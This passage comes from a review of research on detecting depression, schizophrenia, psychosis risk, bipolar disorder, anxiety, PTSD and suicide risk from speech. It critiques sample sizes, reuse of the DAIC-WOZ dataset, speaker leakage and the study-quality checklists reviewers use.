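The instruction raised balanced accuracy by 19 percentage points on average (p = 0.034), almost entirely because the models detected more of the people with depression. The best model's Youden's J rose from 0.22 to 0.52. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because each condition had only about 24 people with depression, which left two or three in each of the ten test groups. Results from groups this small can be unstable, as with the rhythm model's score of 0.36, which is well below chance. But the diagnoses, statements, equipment and algorithms were the same in both conditions, and a change in how people read was enough to move the models from barely useful to moderately accurate.

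For models that use words, what people talk about seems to matter more than anything else reviewers have measured. Fisher and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.75 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.70 for conversations with therapists, although the last figure comes from only two studies. They suggest that direct questions about mood bring out clearer signs of depression. Ishikawa and Duke made a similar comparison within individuals, using a language model to pick out the stretches of each interview with the most talk about depressive symptoms and those with little. A text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average in the symptom-heavy stretches, while an audio model's estimate hardly changed (−0.004). A text model can therefore detect depression far more easily in a study that asks people about their sleep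 and mood than in one that asks about their weekend, even if the participants are equally ill.

### Who takes part

Separating severely depressed patients from healthy volunteers is easier than sorting the people who might come to a clinic, many of whom have mild or ambiguous symptoms. About half of the studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed recruited patients and healthy controls. In one study they describe, a voice-only model did only slightly better than the baseline on an unselected clinical sample. Its performance rose substantially when the researchers kept just the people with the highest and lowest scores on a distress questionnaire, but this only made the task easier.

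The comparison group can matter just as much. Fisher and colleagues list a Korean study that compared 60 depressed patients with 17 people who had other psychiatric illnesses. The model identified 96 per cent of the depressed patients, but it also labelled three-quarters of the other patients as depressed (specificity 0.25). Comparing the depressed patients with healthy people would not have revealed this weakness.

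The samples also contain far more depression than the general population. The average in Maran and colleagues' review was 46 per cent, while the World Health Organization estimate quoted by Ishikawa and Duke is 5.7 per cent of adults. Most studies included too little information about severity for Maran and colleagues to compare mild with severe depression, but they suspect that models miss the milder cases. A person with long-standing depression may speak differently from someone in a first episode, but a single "depressed" label covers both.

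Uy and colleagues found that studies reported and controlled for medication inconsistently. Psychiatric drugs can plausibly affect movement, alertness and thinking, all of which affect speech. If most patients in a study take such drugs and the healthy volunteers do not, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in their voices is due to the illness.

Basic facts about the speakers are often missing too. Only 53 of the 105 studies in Maran and colleagues' review reported the proportion of women, which averaged 61 per cent and ranged from 31 to 100 per cent, and 34 reported participants' ages. Men and women differ in average pitch, and several studies in Uy and colleagues' review found that a feature's relation to illness differed between the sexes or ran in opposite directions. Scimex's *AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* (2026) describes a Brazilian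 study in which some models were over 91 per cent accurate for women but only 78 per cent for men. A single accuracy figure for both sexes would depend on the ratio of women to men in the study.

The mix of languages depends heavily on which studies a reviewer accepts. In Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review, 62 per cent of evaluations (23 of 37) used Chinese-language data, followed by Italian with 11 per cent. They attribute this to the availability of recordings with clinicians' labels. Fisher and colleagues accepted questionnaire labels, so they kept the DAIC-WOZ interviews, and roughly 70 per cent of the results in their review came from English. Either review alone would give a mistaken idea of which languages the field has studied. The difference could be important for acoustic features, since Mandarin, unlike English, uses pitch to distinguish words, and models often lose accuracy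 when researchers move them from one language to another.

### One set of interviews, many papers

Much of the English-language work uses the same 189 interviews, from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). As *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) describes, an animated character called Ellie interviewed each participant in North American English while a person in another room controlled her, hence "Wizard of Oz". The interviews are semi-structured, so Ellie draws on a controlled set of prompts and participants answer in their own words. The dataset includes audio, transcripts, facial measurements and each participant's PHQ-8 score.

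The DAIC-WOZ participants were volunteers, and no clinician diagnosed them for the dataset. Maran and colleagues put the ratio of non-depressed to depressed participants at about four to one, but at the usual cut-off of 10 the counts are 133 and 56, or 2.4 to one. Papers disagree on other small details too. Neuberg, De Prisco and colleagues (2026), in *Automated speech analysis in depressive disorder*, report 55 depressed and 133 non-depressed participants in 185 recordings, although those counts add up to 188. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) counts only scores above 10 as depressed, so anyone who scored exactly 10 would be classed as non-depressed. It also describes known faults in some sessions, including audio that is out of step with the transcript, long interruptions, and labels that do not match the questionnaire scores. The study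 excluded the faulty sessions, while other teams have repaired them by hand, so two papers that both use DAIC-WOZ may not have used quite the same data.

The team that released the interviews also divided them into 107 for training, 35 for validation (tuning) and 47 for testing. Studies do not all use this split in the same way. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, found that only 20 of 66 papers predicting PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ reported results on a held-out test set. The others reported results only for the validation set. PHQ-8 scores also vary less in the training set, where the standard deviation is 5.5 points, than in the validation and test sets, where it is about 6.5.

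Depression is also more common among the women in this dataset than among the men. According to Maran and colleagues, there are about five depressed women for every eight non-depressed women, but only two depressed men for every seven non-depressed men. If these ratios hold across all 189 people, a rule that labelled every woman depressed and every man not depressed would have a sensitivity of about 0.59, a specificity of about 0.60 and a J of about 0.19. That J is higher than some trained models have achieved on this dataset, although the rule uses only each person's sex.

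DAIC-WOZ became the standard because large alternatives were lacking, according to *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026). Of Maran and colleagues' 105 studies, 35 used it. More than half of Fisher and colleagues' results came from it or from a related set such as E-DAIC, which extends it to 275 people. Five of the ten screening studies that *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* tabulates also used DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC or both.

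When 35 teams analyse interviews with the same 189 people, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each team had recruited its own 189. Suppose that, by chance, the depressed volunteers in this group pause unusually often. Every team will find that pauses predict depression, but their agreement will not show whether this is true of depressed people elsewhere. The same problem arises with anything odd about the recording room or the interview, including Ellie's prompts, which can themselves reveal who is depressed.

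In their meta-analysis, Maran and colleagues treated studies that share participants as independent, so the confidence interval around their pooled best accuracy is probably too narrow.

Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable for comparing methods. If many teams test their models on the same few dozen people and publish only those that beat the best previous score, the best score will rise even if the methods haven't improved. Ishikawa and Duke measured how reliable model rankings are on E-DAIC, whose official test set has 56 people. They built 96 models by combining eight sets of inputs, two ways of summarising an interview and six learning algorithms. They ranked the models twice, once by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and once on the official test set.

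The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.70. The best model in cross-validation came twentieth on the official test, and the winner of the official test had come forty-first in cross-validation. No model was in the top three of both rankings. Ishikawa and Duke then drew 4,000 new test groups at random from the same 56 people, allowing repeats, to simulate recruiting a slightly different group each time. The official winner came first in only 32 per cent of these groups, and its rank was mostly between first and nineteenth. The official test can separate good models from poor ones, but beating an earlier paper's model by a few points is very weak evidence of improvement.

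One advantage of sharing data is that differences in recruitment cannot explain why results on DAIC-WOZ disagree. In the table of ten screening studies, F1 scores on DAIC-WOZ range from 0.74 to 0.99. Because these studies drew on the same pool of speakers, questions and microphones, the spread has to come from what the researchers did with the recordings, such as whether they used the words or the sound, which model they chose, and how they tested it.

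### Which differences explain the results

Reviewers can use meta-regression to test whether design choices explain the variation between results. It treats each study's result as a data point and estimates whether a characteristic of the study, such as its sample size, predicts that result. Maran and colleagues tested ten characteristics: publication type, algorithm, speech features, speech task, reference standard, validation approach, dataset, language, participants' average age and sample size.

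Only two factors, the speech features and the algorithm, made a statistically significant difference. The highest accuracies varied with both (p = 0.04 for each), and the highest sensitivity (p = 0.05) and specificity (p = 0.004) also varied with the speech features. Studies did best with features based on the Teager energy operator, a formula meant to capture irregular airflow in the vocal tract. Among the algorithms, neural networks generally did best and naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, did worst.

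These findings are less certain than they look. Testing ten characteristics against four performance measures, for both the highest and lowest results, allows up to 80 tests. If none of the characteristics mattered, about four tests would still reach p = 0.05 by chance, and four did. Speech features may well have a real effect, because chance would not usually produce a p-value as low as 0.004 or make three of the four results about speech features. But those three results come from overlapping sets of studies, and only eight studies used Teager features. Maran and colleagues advise caution because most of the samples were small.

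The reference standard, the speech task, the dataset and the language made no significant difference to any measure, but these choices may still matter. Maran and colleagues' categories are so broad that each mixes studies that differ in important ways, and this variation hides the differences between categories. For example, an instruction made a difference of 19 percentage points in Bauer and colleagues' experiment, but both halves of that experiment count as "reading".

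The studies' characteristics are also correlated. A study that uses DAIC-WOZ also has questionnaire labels, English speakers, an interview and at most 189 participants. If interviews raise accuracy while noisy questionnaire labels lower it, the two effects can cancel out, and testing one characteristic at a time will reveal neither. Ten studies did not report their speech task and 71 did not report participants' ages, which makes such effects even harder to detect. The outcome in the meta-regression is also the best or worst of several scores, which depends partly on luck.

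The null result for validation approach is the easiest to misread. Maran and colleagues sorted studies by whether they held out a single test set, used cross-validation in several folds, or left out one case at a time. These categories don't separate studies that had recordings of the same person in both the training and test data from studies that didn't. Two studies can both report "ten-fold cross-validation" when one tested its model only on new speakers and the other tested it on speakers who were also in the training data.

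Fisher and colleagues' meta-regressions also explained little of the variation between studies. Only the source of the text was significant (p = 0.032), and it accounted for 13.6 per cent. Language, feature type, classifier, sample size, balance between the groups and risk of bias each accounted for less than 8 per cent and were not significant. The simpler subgroup comparisons gave p-values below 0.001 for language, feature type and classifier, but these are hard to believe when confidence intervals overlap as much as those for English (0.71 to 0.83) and for languages other than English and Chinese (0.76 to 0.86).

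The source of the material mattered in Fisher and colleagues' review but not in Maran and colleagues', which makes sense because words depend heavily on the question. All the models that Fisher and colleagues reviewed use words, while only 15 of Maran and colleagues' 105 studies used any features of the words. More than 85 per cent of the variation between the language studies is still unexplained. Fisher and colleagues think it probably comes from differences in how researchers validated their models, prepared their data and chose their participants.

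## What do the reviews find for disorders other than depression?

Most of the research so far concerns depression. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues mapped, 56 examined depression, nine anxiety, eight bipolar disorder or mania, and three post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Ten covered other outcomes, including schizophrenia, suicide risk, insomnia and loneliness.

These counts exaggerate the imbalance. The search terms that Uy and colleagues name include "depression", "anxiety" and "burnout" but not "schizophrenia", "bipolar" or "suicide". Reviewers who searched specifically for those topics found 46 articles on the voice in schizophrenia, 43 studies of speech in bipolar disorder and 33 on suicide risk.

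The studies differ in what they can show. Some report average differences between groups, for example that patients pause longer than healthy people. Others train a classifier and test it on people who were not in the training data. In the hardest design, researchers record people before they fall ill and try to predict who will.

### Schizophrenia

In *Voice Patterns in Schizophrenia* (2019), Parola, Simonsen and colleagues pooled the differences between patients and healthy controls from 55 studies, with 1,254 patients and 699 controls. They express each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The I² values below are calculated from their published Q statistics. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen patient differs from a randomly chosen control in the direction shown, if both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

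| Measure | Studies | Patients compared with controls (g) | 95% interval | I² | Chance for a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pauses | 9 | 1.89 (longer) | 0.72 to 3.21 | 89% | 91% |
| Share of time spent speaking | 11 | −1.26 (less) | −2.26 to −0.25 | 91% | 81% |
| Speech rate | 11 | −0.75 (slower) | −1.51 to 0.04 | 90% | 70% |
| Pitch variability | 11 | −0.55 (less) | −1.06 to −0.10 | 83% | 65% |
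| Average pitch | 4 | 0.25 (higher) | −0.72 to 1.30 | 64% | 57% |

As in depression, timing separates patients from controls better than pitch does, but the size of every difference varies widely between studies. For pauses, the between-study variance is 3.13, which implies a true difference between about −1.6 and 5.4 in 95 per cent of settings, so in some settings patients would pause less than controls. The pause studies also showed signs of publication bias, so the effect for pauses, the largest in the table, is probably overestimated.

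Some of the disagreement comes from the speech task. Conversation and free speech generally produced the biggest differences, while reading aloud or repeating numbers produced the smallest. Patients also differ in their symptoms, and the voice seems to reflect particular ones. Those who spent less time speaking had higher ratings for poverty of speech (correlation −0.41) and flattened emotion (−0.38), but time spent speaking had almost no relation to overall severity of illness (−0.03).

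Even the large average difference in pauses does not amount to a test, because researchers calculated it knowing who was ill. A test needs a cut-off that is fixed in advance and applied to people without using their diagnoses. Parola and colleagues estimate that the differences they found would separate patients from controls with 66 to 80 per cent accuracy in the original samples, and probably less in new people. They consider the effects too small for practical use.

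Even a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity would have very low precision where schizophrenia is rare. If 1 per cent of the people tested had the illness, only about 4 per cent of those flagged would have it.

Combining many acoustic features might distinguish patients from controls better than using one. Parola and colleagues report larger differences between the two groups when people rate voices by ear than when studies use single acoustic measures, perhaps because listeners combine several cues. The four machine-learning studies in their review reported cross-validated accuracies from just over 75 to 87.5 per cent.

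A larger study has since produced a similar figure. In *Acoustic speech markers for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, de Boer, Voppel and colleagues (2023) interviewed 142 Dutch patients and 142 controls of similar age and sex about neutral topics, for 11 minutes on average. They calculated 88 standard acoustic features for each speaker and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, leaving out ten people at a time for testing. The model was 86.2 per cent accurate, with a sensitivity of 85.1 per cent and a specificity of 87.2 per cent (Youden's J of 0.72). Accuracy was only 74.2 per cent, and J 0.46, for a task that a clinician might find more useful, telling patients with mainly positive symptoms (such as delusions) from those with mainly negative ones (such as social withdrawal).

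Testing a classifier on held-out people gives stronger evidence than a group difference. However, the test participants came from the same dataset as the training participants, and clinicians seldom need help to tell a patient with diagnosed schizophrenia from a healthy volunteer. Lombardo and colleagues list four smaller studies, with 56 to 80 participants each, whose accuracies range from 79 to 98.2 per cent, with the highest in the smallest study. In two of the others, two-thirds of the participants were patients, so labelling everyone a patient would have been about 67 per cent accurate.

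Recent samples are not necessarily larger. In *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis*, Rajher, Marinković and colleagues (2025) analysed verbal fluency tests from 126 Slovene speakers, 58 of them with schizophrenia. Most studies also compare patients only with healthy people who speak the same language. But in *Relative importance of speech and voice features in the classification of schizophrenia*, Berardi, Brosch and colleagues (2023) tried to tell schizophrenia from depression, with 20 people per group, and in *Voice Patterns as Markers of Schizophrenia*, Parola, Simonsen and colleagues later compared languages.

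Other researchers estimate how severe a patient's symptoms are, usually against the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which a clinician fills in. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only*, a study across several centres and languages, lists 14 earlier studies from a search up to August 2025. Ten sorted patients into low and high scores, with F1 scores from 0.60 to 0.85. Six, including two of those ten, estimated the scores themselves, with errors of up to 8.04 points on a scale from 18 to 126. Whether that is a good result depends on how much the patients differed, because if most of them had similar scores, a model that gave everyone the average would also have a small error.

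### Predicting psychosis

People with an "at-risk mental state" are mostly young and have mild or brief psychotic symptoms or other signs of vulnerability. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 29 to 36 per cent of people at high risk developed psychosis within three years. Interviews can identify people at risk but are poor at predicting which of them will develop psychosis. Researchers hope that speech analysis can predict this, because disorganised thinking may show in language before other symptoms are obvious.

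They most often measure semantic coherence, meaning how closely each phrase relates to the next. Software first represents each word as a list of numbers. In latent semantic analysis, the technique behind the best-known studies, these numbers depend on which words occur in the same passages across a large body of text, so "doctor" and "nurse" get similar lists. The software then averages the lists for the words in each phrase and calculates the cosine of the angle between the averages for neighbouring phrases. The cosine is 1 when the averages point in the same direction and close to 0 when the phrases are unrelated.

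For example, a speaker's first three phrases might have the values (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), though real lists contain hundreds of numbers. The cosine between the first and second phrases is (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) = 0.99, so the speaker has stayed on the subject. The cosine between the second and third is (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√5 × √10) = 0.71, which suggests a change of subject. Researchers then summarise the whole recording, for example by its average or lowest cosine, or by how much the cosines vary.

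A low coherence score can indicate wandering thought, but it can also come from someone who changes the subject for a good reason. A speaker who keeps repeating the same sentence scores a perfect 1. This makes it hard to say what a healthy score is, and the findings conflict. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 studies with 1,313 participants. Fourteen of the studies had between 24 and 93 at-risk participants, and the other had 167. Three studies found less coherence in at-risk people than in healthy controls. In a fourth, most at-risk people had the same language profile as the controls. A fifth found more coherence in the at-risk group, though its researchers still trained a classifier that separated the two groups with 79.6 per cent accuracy.

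The findings may conflict partly because "coherence" covers different measures. Some teams compare every pair of sentences instead of only neighbouring ones. Others use newer neural networks, which take a word's context into account, or draw speech as a network of linked words and measure how well connected it is. Zhang and colleagues also found that at-risk people used simpler sentences in three studies, and that people who later became psychotic had less connected speech.

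Differences between at-risk and healthy people do not show who will become ill, so researchers have to follow at-risk people over time to find out. For *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*, Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) screened 2,260 articles on seven kinds of disorder and found 11 studies that recorded speech from young people or their parents and then followed the young people. Five concerned psychosis, three depression and three attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). None concerned bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, substance use or eating disorders.

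The table combines the main psychosis results from the two reviews.

| What the researchers measured | At-risk people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, vowels and the sound spectrum | 32 | 85 to 95% accuracy |
| Coherence, phrase length and determiners (words such as "which") | 34 | 100% accuracy |
| Poverty of content, and words about voices and sounds | 40 | 90% accuracy |
| Illogical thinking, as rated by people | 54 | 69% accuracy |
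| Coherence and possessive pronouns | 93 | 79% accuracy; AUC 0.87, and 0.72 in a separate cohort |

The three smallest studies have the three best results. Two of them may also share participants, since both took place in New York with similar groups, one of 21 men and 11 women (mean age 21.8) and the other of 23 men and 11 women (mean age 21.4).

The study of 93 people is the most informative because its researchers tested the model on a separate cohort. The model's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.72 in that cohort, which is still well above chance. The accuracy of 79 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because if 29 to 36 per cent of at-risk people become psychotic, predicting that nobody will is right 64 to 71 per cent of the time.

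Work on risk of psychosis therefore includes studies that predict later outcomes, which are rare in this literature, but the evidence comes from very few people. Only four of Sellier Silva and colleagues' 11 studies measured speech by computer. In the others, people rated or counted features of recordings, and in four studies the recordings were of parents talking about their children. One found that mothers' criticism of their children at about age four and a half predicted ADHD at age nine. Another counted how often parents and their one-year-olds vocalised and found no relation to ADHD at age seven.

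### Bipolar disorder

Speech could be especially useful for monitoring bipolar disorder, because a person's mood moves between mania, depression and stable periods (euthymia), and one phone could record their speech in all three. *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 studies, each with between 4 and 141 patients. The 24 studies of acoustic features averaged about 42 participants, and the 19 studies of words averaged about 28.

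During mania, patients had pressured speech, lost their train of thought, repeated words and made more grammatical errors. During depression, they said less and used more personal pronouns. Classifiers that used such features to recognise a patient's current mood had AUCs from 0.63 to 0.89. Diagnosis looked harder than recognising mood, as one team's model for distinguishing 121 patients with bipolar disorder from patients with unipolar depression had an AUC of only 0.58.

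Researchers can collect speech from phone calls without asking patients to do anything extra. In the most extensive example, they analysed the routine calls of 51 patients over a mean of 208 days. Their model classified mood as stable, depressed, or manic or mixed with 71 per cent accuracy. It recognised 83 per cent of stable periods and 62 per cent of depressed ones, but did less well on manic and mixed states. As mania became more severe, men's speech became louder and faster, while women's became quieter, lower and less clear, so a single rule would not work for both sexes.

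A rate of 83 per cent also means the model misclassified 17 per cent of stable periods. With weekly assessments at that error rate, a patient who stayed well all year would get about nine false alarms.

In a study of telephone interviews with 47 patients, features of the dialogue between patient and clinician helped to identify depressive episodes, and clinicians spoke differently depending on the patient's mood. Individual speech habits also affect how well algorithms work. In a study of 21 patients with mania, one algorithm could tell mania from a stable mood within a single patient but did poorly across several patients. A second algorithm reached 72 per cent accuracy across patients.

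Fourteen of the 43 studies followed patients over time, for between two days and 16 months, but Zaher and colleagues found no study that predicted a coming change of mood. Patients and clinicians would need such a prediction to act before an episode. The phone-call study compared the patient's speech in each period with their mood in that same period. The evidence for bipolar disorder therefore consists of group differences and classifiers of current mood.

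### Anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder

There is less evidence on anxiety than on depression. Uy and colleagues found nine studies, with less agreement about the direction of speech changes than for depression. They do not give a typical size for these nine, but the median across all 68 studies was 104 participants. In a large online sample, people with more severe anxiety differed in how long they spoke, in shimmer (irregular loudness from one vocal-fold cycle to the next) and in how many negative words they used. The associations were statistically significant but small, so this group-level finding is of little use for judging one person.

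Another team classified people from interviews with a virtual agent and reported moderate performance. Only one of the studies that Uy and colleagues describe predicted a later outcome. Its researchers used adolescents' voices to predict who would develop social anxiety disorder, and the predictive features differed between girls and boys.

The highest figure for anxiety comes from a study in Lombardo and colleagues' review, in which a model trained on several disorders recognised generalised anxiety disorder with an AUC of 0.985. Only four patients in the study had that disorder. The study also reported a sensitivity of 0.92, which is impossible if each of the four patients is counted once, so the scores must have been calculated on segments of recordings. They are very weak evidence of how well the model would recognise anxiety in other people.

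For PTSD, Uy and colleagues found three studies. One trained an acoustic model on male veterans and reported an AUC of 0.954. The model's features included slower articulation, less variation in tone and flatter energy. However, de Boer and colleagues warn that starting from tens of thousands of acoustic features, as they note this study did, leads to overfitting. If 20,000 features had no relation to PTSD, about 1,000 would still differ between the groups by chance at p < 0.05, and a model could rely on them. The result may also not apply to women, because another study found substantial differences between the sexes in the voice features related to PTSD. The third found that screening worked better when researchers analysed emotional passages instead of the whole recording.

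Lombardo and colleagues describe a study of vowel space in 253 people that found a more modest group difference. The 88 people classified by questionnaire as having PTSD had a vowel space 0.34 standard deviations smaller than that of the other 165 (p = 0.01). This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, compared with 0.62 for depression in the same sample, so a small vowel space is not specific to PTSD. Neither review describes a study that used speech to predict who would develop PTSD after a traumatic event.

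### Suicide risk

Marie, Machart and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies in *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment*. Sample sizes ranged from 16 to 1,179 people, with a median of 67. Six studies only tested for group differences, and the other 27 assessed how well classifiers could sort people by risk. The definition of "at risk" varied between studies and could be suicidal thoughts, a past attempt, a high score on a scale or a clinician's judgement.

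Marie and colleagues conclude that the voices of people at risk consistently differ from those of others. Many of the differences are statistically significant, but their direction varies between the studies they compare. In one study, people at risk read a text at a lower average pitch than the comparison group (214 Hz against 236 Hz). In another, adolescents at risk spoke at a higher pitch (221 Hz against 151 Hz). Jitter on the vowel "a" was about twice as high in the at-risk group in one study and lower in another. A model trained on one study could therefore misclassify participants in another.

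The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.985. The highest comes from a study of 281 people that used recordings of telephone helpline calls, where the classifier's accuracy was 99.85 per cent. A single mistake among 281 people would lower accuracy to 99.64 per cent, so the researchers must have measured accuracy over units smaller than a person, such as segments of a call.

Distinguishing people at risk from healthy volunteers is of limited use in a psychiatric ward, where most patients are unwell in some way. It is harder to distinguish them from depressed patients who are not at risk. Marie and colleagues put accuracy for this comparison at about 60 per cent, citing two studies, although elsewhere they give 75 per cent for one of the two. Other small studies reported 80 per cent and, with only 30 participants, 93 per cent.

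Information unrelated to the voice can greatly improve results. In one study of 20 people, a speech model's balanced accuracy rose from 66.2 per cent to 94.4 per cent when the researchers added information such as earlier suicide attempts and access to firearms. A clinician can learn those facts by asking, so the combined figure is a poor measure of what speech contributes.

Very few of these studies followed people over time. In the clearest example, researchers tried to detect changes in risk within the same 104 people. The acoustic model had an AUC of 0.67 for the first two months and 0.56, only slightly better than guessing, for the next two.

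## How do reviewers judge the quality of a study?

Systematic reviewers usually assess each study with a published checklist. Most checklists lead to a rating of risk of bias, which is how likely the study's design is to have distorted its result. Reviewers of speech research have borrowed checklists that medical researchers developed for other kinds of study, and a study can pass one checklist and fail another.

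### What the checklists cover

Suppose a clinic records 120 consecutive adults referred for low mood as each describes a picture for two minutes. On the same day, a psychiatrist who has not heard the recordings interviews everyone and diagnoses depression in 50 of them. The researchers cut each recording into 40 segments and calculate 88 acoustic features for each segment. They train a model on a random 80 per cent of the 4,800 segments and test it on the rest. With a threshold fixed in advance, the model classifies 94 per cent of the test segments correctly.

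Patient selection and diagnosis were more careful in this invented study than in most of the real ones. But it has speaker leakage, because each person has on average 32 segments in the training data and eight in the test data. This makes the 94 per cent a poor guide to how well the model would work on new people.

QUADAS-2 (2011) is the usual checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewers answer questions in four domains and rate each domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear:

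- Patient selection: did the researchers enrol a consecutive or random sample, or did they compare known patients with healthy volunteers?
- Index test (the test under study): did they interpret its results without knowing the diagnoses, and fix the threshold in advance?
- Reference standard: is it likely to classify people correctly, and did the person applying it know the result of the index test?
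- Flow and timing: did the two tests take place close together, and did the analysis include everyone?

Reviewers also rate the first three domains for applicability, meaning how well the study's patients, test and diagnoses match the review's question.

The hypothetical study would probably be rated as having a low risk of bias in all four domains, even though its model was trained on other speech segments from the people in the test set. A strict reviewer might count this as prior knowledge of their diagnoses, but the question about knowing the diagnoses is meant for human readers, such as a radiologist who has seen the biopsy report before looking at the scan.

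PROBAST (2019) is a checklist for prediction models, which combine several measurements into one estimate. Its domains are participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a high risk in any one of them makes the whole study high risk. The invented study would fail on analysis because it has 50 people with depression for 88 features, or about 0.6 per feature. *Risk prediction models for depression in cancer survivors*, a review that does not concern speech, counted fewer than 20 per feature as a fault. The researchers also did not check calibration, for example whether about 70 per cent of people given a score of 0.7 really are depressed.

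PROBAST is strict enough that a whole field can get the same rating. Every study in the review of cancer survivors was rated at high risk of bias. The invented study would get that rating even if its researchers had kept each person's segments together, so a reader could not tell from the overall rating whether the model had been tested on voices it was trained on.

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) assessed whether researchers had tested on new people and whether information had leaked during tuning. It also rated any study without an external test set as high risk. Because this question alone could determine a rating, the review calculated the ratings with and without it, and separately reported how many studies had an independent external evaluation.

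PROBAST+AI (2025) updates PROBAST for machine learning and assesses a model's development and evaluation separately. In the invented study, a reviewer could criticise the development for its small sample and the evaluation for its leaked speakers. *Analysis of postpartum and other depression detection using machine learning* (2026) is one of the reviews that use PROBAST+AI, with 34 questions across the four domains.

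The Newcastle–Ottawa Scale is for cohort studies, which follow people over time, and case-control studies, which compare people with a condition to people without it. Reviewers award up to nine stars: four for how the researchers selected participants, two for whether they made the groups comparable, and three for how they measured the outcome (or, in case-control studies, the exposure). The invented study might get five. It would lose two stars for not adjusting for differences such as age and sex, and two more because it did not follow people who were well at the start. The scale has no question about training and test data, so leakage would not lower the score.

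TRIPOD+AI, the guideline by Collins and colleagues, lists 27 items that authors should report. It does not measure risk of bias. If the invented study's authors wrote that they had divided the data by segment, they would comply with the item on data use, and an attentive reader would notice the leak. If they wrote only "80/20 split", the reader could not detect it. *MRI-Based Radiomics and Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Recurrence and Prognostic Outcomes*, a review of models for tongue cancer, uses TRIPOD+AI only to summarise what authors disclosed, and PROBAST to judge bias.

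### What the reviewers concluded

Four of the reviews described earlier include ratings of study quality. Briganti and Lechien (2025) rated another 12 studies in their *Journal of Voice* review, *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression*.

| Review | Studies | Checklist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maran and colleagues | 105, depression | Modified QUADAS-2 | 47.6% at high risk in at least one domain |
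| Liu and colleagues | 25, depression | QUADAS-2 | Average of 3.3 out of 4; "high quality" |
| Briganti and Lechien | 12, mostly depression | QUADAS-2 | High risk in 6 (text) or 10 (table) |
| *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* | 96, 20 diseases | QUADAS-2 and a version for prognosis | Most at high risk in patient selection and index test |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15, psychosis risk | JBI cross-sectional checklist | 13 of high quality |

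Maran and colleagues give the most detail. Their version of QUADAS-2 replaces "flow and timing" with an "analysis" domain for machine learning.

| Domain | Studies at low risk | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53% | 39% did not clearly avoid inappropriate exclusions |
| Index test | 94% | In 74%, unclear whether researchers extracted features without knowing who was depressed |
| Reference standard | 81% | In 81%, unclear how much time passed between recording and assessment |
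| Analysis | 44% | In 93%, too little information to confirm sound data preparation; only 22% analysed everyone enrolled |

The reported 93 per cent may be too low, because the count printed beside it, 102 of 105, is 97 per cent. Either way, for nearly all the studies, the reviewers could not confirm that the data preparation was sound. The preparation was not necessarily faulty, but the results are hard to check.

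### Why the verdicts differ

The reviewers converted their answers into verdicts in different ways. Maran and colleagues counted studies with at least one high-risk domain, while Liu and colleagues averaged scores across domains. An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose that 12 of 25 studies have a fault that invalidates their results but lowers their scores by only one point out of four, and the other 13 have perfect scores. The average is (12 × 3 + 13 × 4) / 25 = 3.52, above the 3.3 that Liu and colleagues took as a sign of high quality. The developers of QUADAS-2 advise against summary scores for this kind of reason. Liu and colleagues also give an applicability score of 3.1 out of 4, although QUADAS-2 rates applicability in only three domains.

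Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Maran and colleagues judged the reference standard appropriate in 91.4 per cent of studies, although well over half of the studies used self-report questionnaires. Nine studies fell short, about as many as the eight that did not report how they decided who was depressed. Briganti and Lechien's table puts ten of 12 studies at high risk in this domain. Two of these diagnosed participants using DSM-5 criteria or a structured clinical interview, which are stronger methods than a questionnaire. Briganti and Lechien marked them down for lacking external validation, which is a real weakness but has no bearing on whether the diagnoses were right.

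The reviewers also rated 11 of the 12 studies at high risk for flow and timing, usually because the study was cross-sectional and did not follow participants over time. Follow-up matters for predicting who will become ill, whereas a test for current depression only needs the recording and the diagnosis to be close together in time, which is easy in a cross-sectional study. The table therefore probably overstates the problems in that domain. The review's text gives a milder assessment, with six studies at high risk overall and reference-standard problems in four.

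Some questions in the modified QUADAS-2 may even favour studies that the original would mark down. Maran and colleagues credited 60 per cent of studies with a balance of depressed and non-depressed participants. Balance helps when training a classifier, but researchers often achieve it by recruiting patients and healthy volunteers separately, which the original QUADAS-2 treats as a source of bias. The invented clinic study, which took patients as they came and had 50 depressed people out of 120, might lose credit for being unbalanced.

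The reviews differ most in their ratings of the index test. Maran and colleagues rated it at low risk of bias in 94 per cent of studies, and Briganti and Lechien in nine of 12, but the review of 96 studies found a high risk in most. That review covers 20 diseases, so its studies may differ from the others, and the reviewers may also have applied different standards. Briganti and Lechien gave a low-risk rating to a study that reported 96.49 per cent accuracy on the DAIC-WOZ interviews, citing its pretrained model and automatic feature extraction, neither of which guarantees a fair test.

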